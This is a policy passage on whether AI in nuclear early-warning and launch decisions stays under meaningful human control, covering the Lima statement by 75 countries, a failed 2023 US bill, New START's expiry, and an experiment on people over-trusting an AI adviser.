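| December 2026 | The 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons | A call for all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control |

A stricter bipartisan bill was introduced in the US Congress in 2023 but did not pass before that Congress ended. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, it would have barred federal money for AI that launches nuclear weapons, or selects targets for them, without meaningful human control.

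Several nuclear powers have also been reluctant to accept such commitments from outside. The United States and Russia voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference where the 75 countries made their call on 4 December 2026, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026). The United Nations had announced a broader initiative on military AI in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in 2026. None of the statements in the table provides for inspections.

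The scope of the promises matters as much as who made them. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning that leads to it. A president could comply with the statement by approving the first option within two minutes, after software had judged the warning, written the summary and ranked the options. The American wording of 2022 goes further, because actions "critical to informing" a president's decision would naturally include a duty officer's assessment. But it requires only that a person take part, not that the person can see the sensor data, knows how the system fails, or has time to object. These were among the conditions that helped Petrov, and the crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft mostly lacked them.

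In Tao's experiment, people made every launch decision themselves. The 11 who followed a trusted adviser even though the data looked calm exercised human control in the sense of the Lima statement.

A third group in the same experiment had seen the adviser fail badly in an earlier crisis, when it gave an unreasonably high estimate of the danger in a low-risk scenario. Only 9.1 per cent of that group launched in the fifth crisis, about the same share as among people with no adviser. A more demanding commitment by governments could require this kind of practice for anyone who judges warnings with the help of AI, along with direct access to the sensor data and a minimum time to decide. The Lima statement and the 2022 review require none of these.
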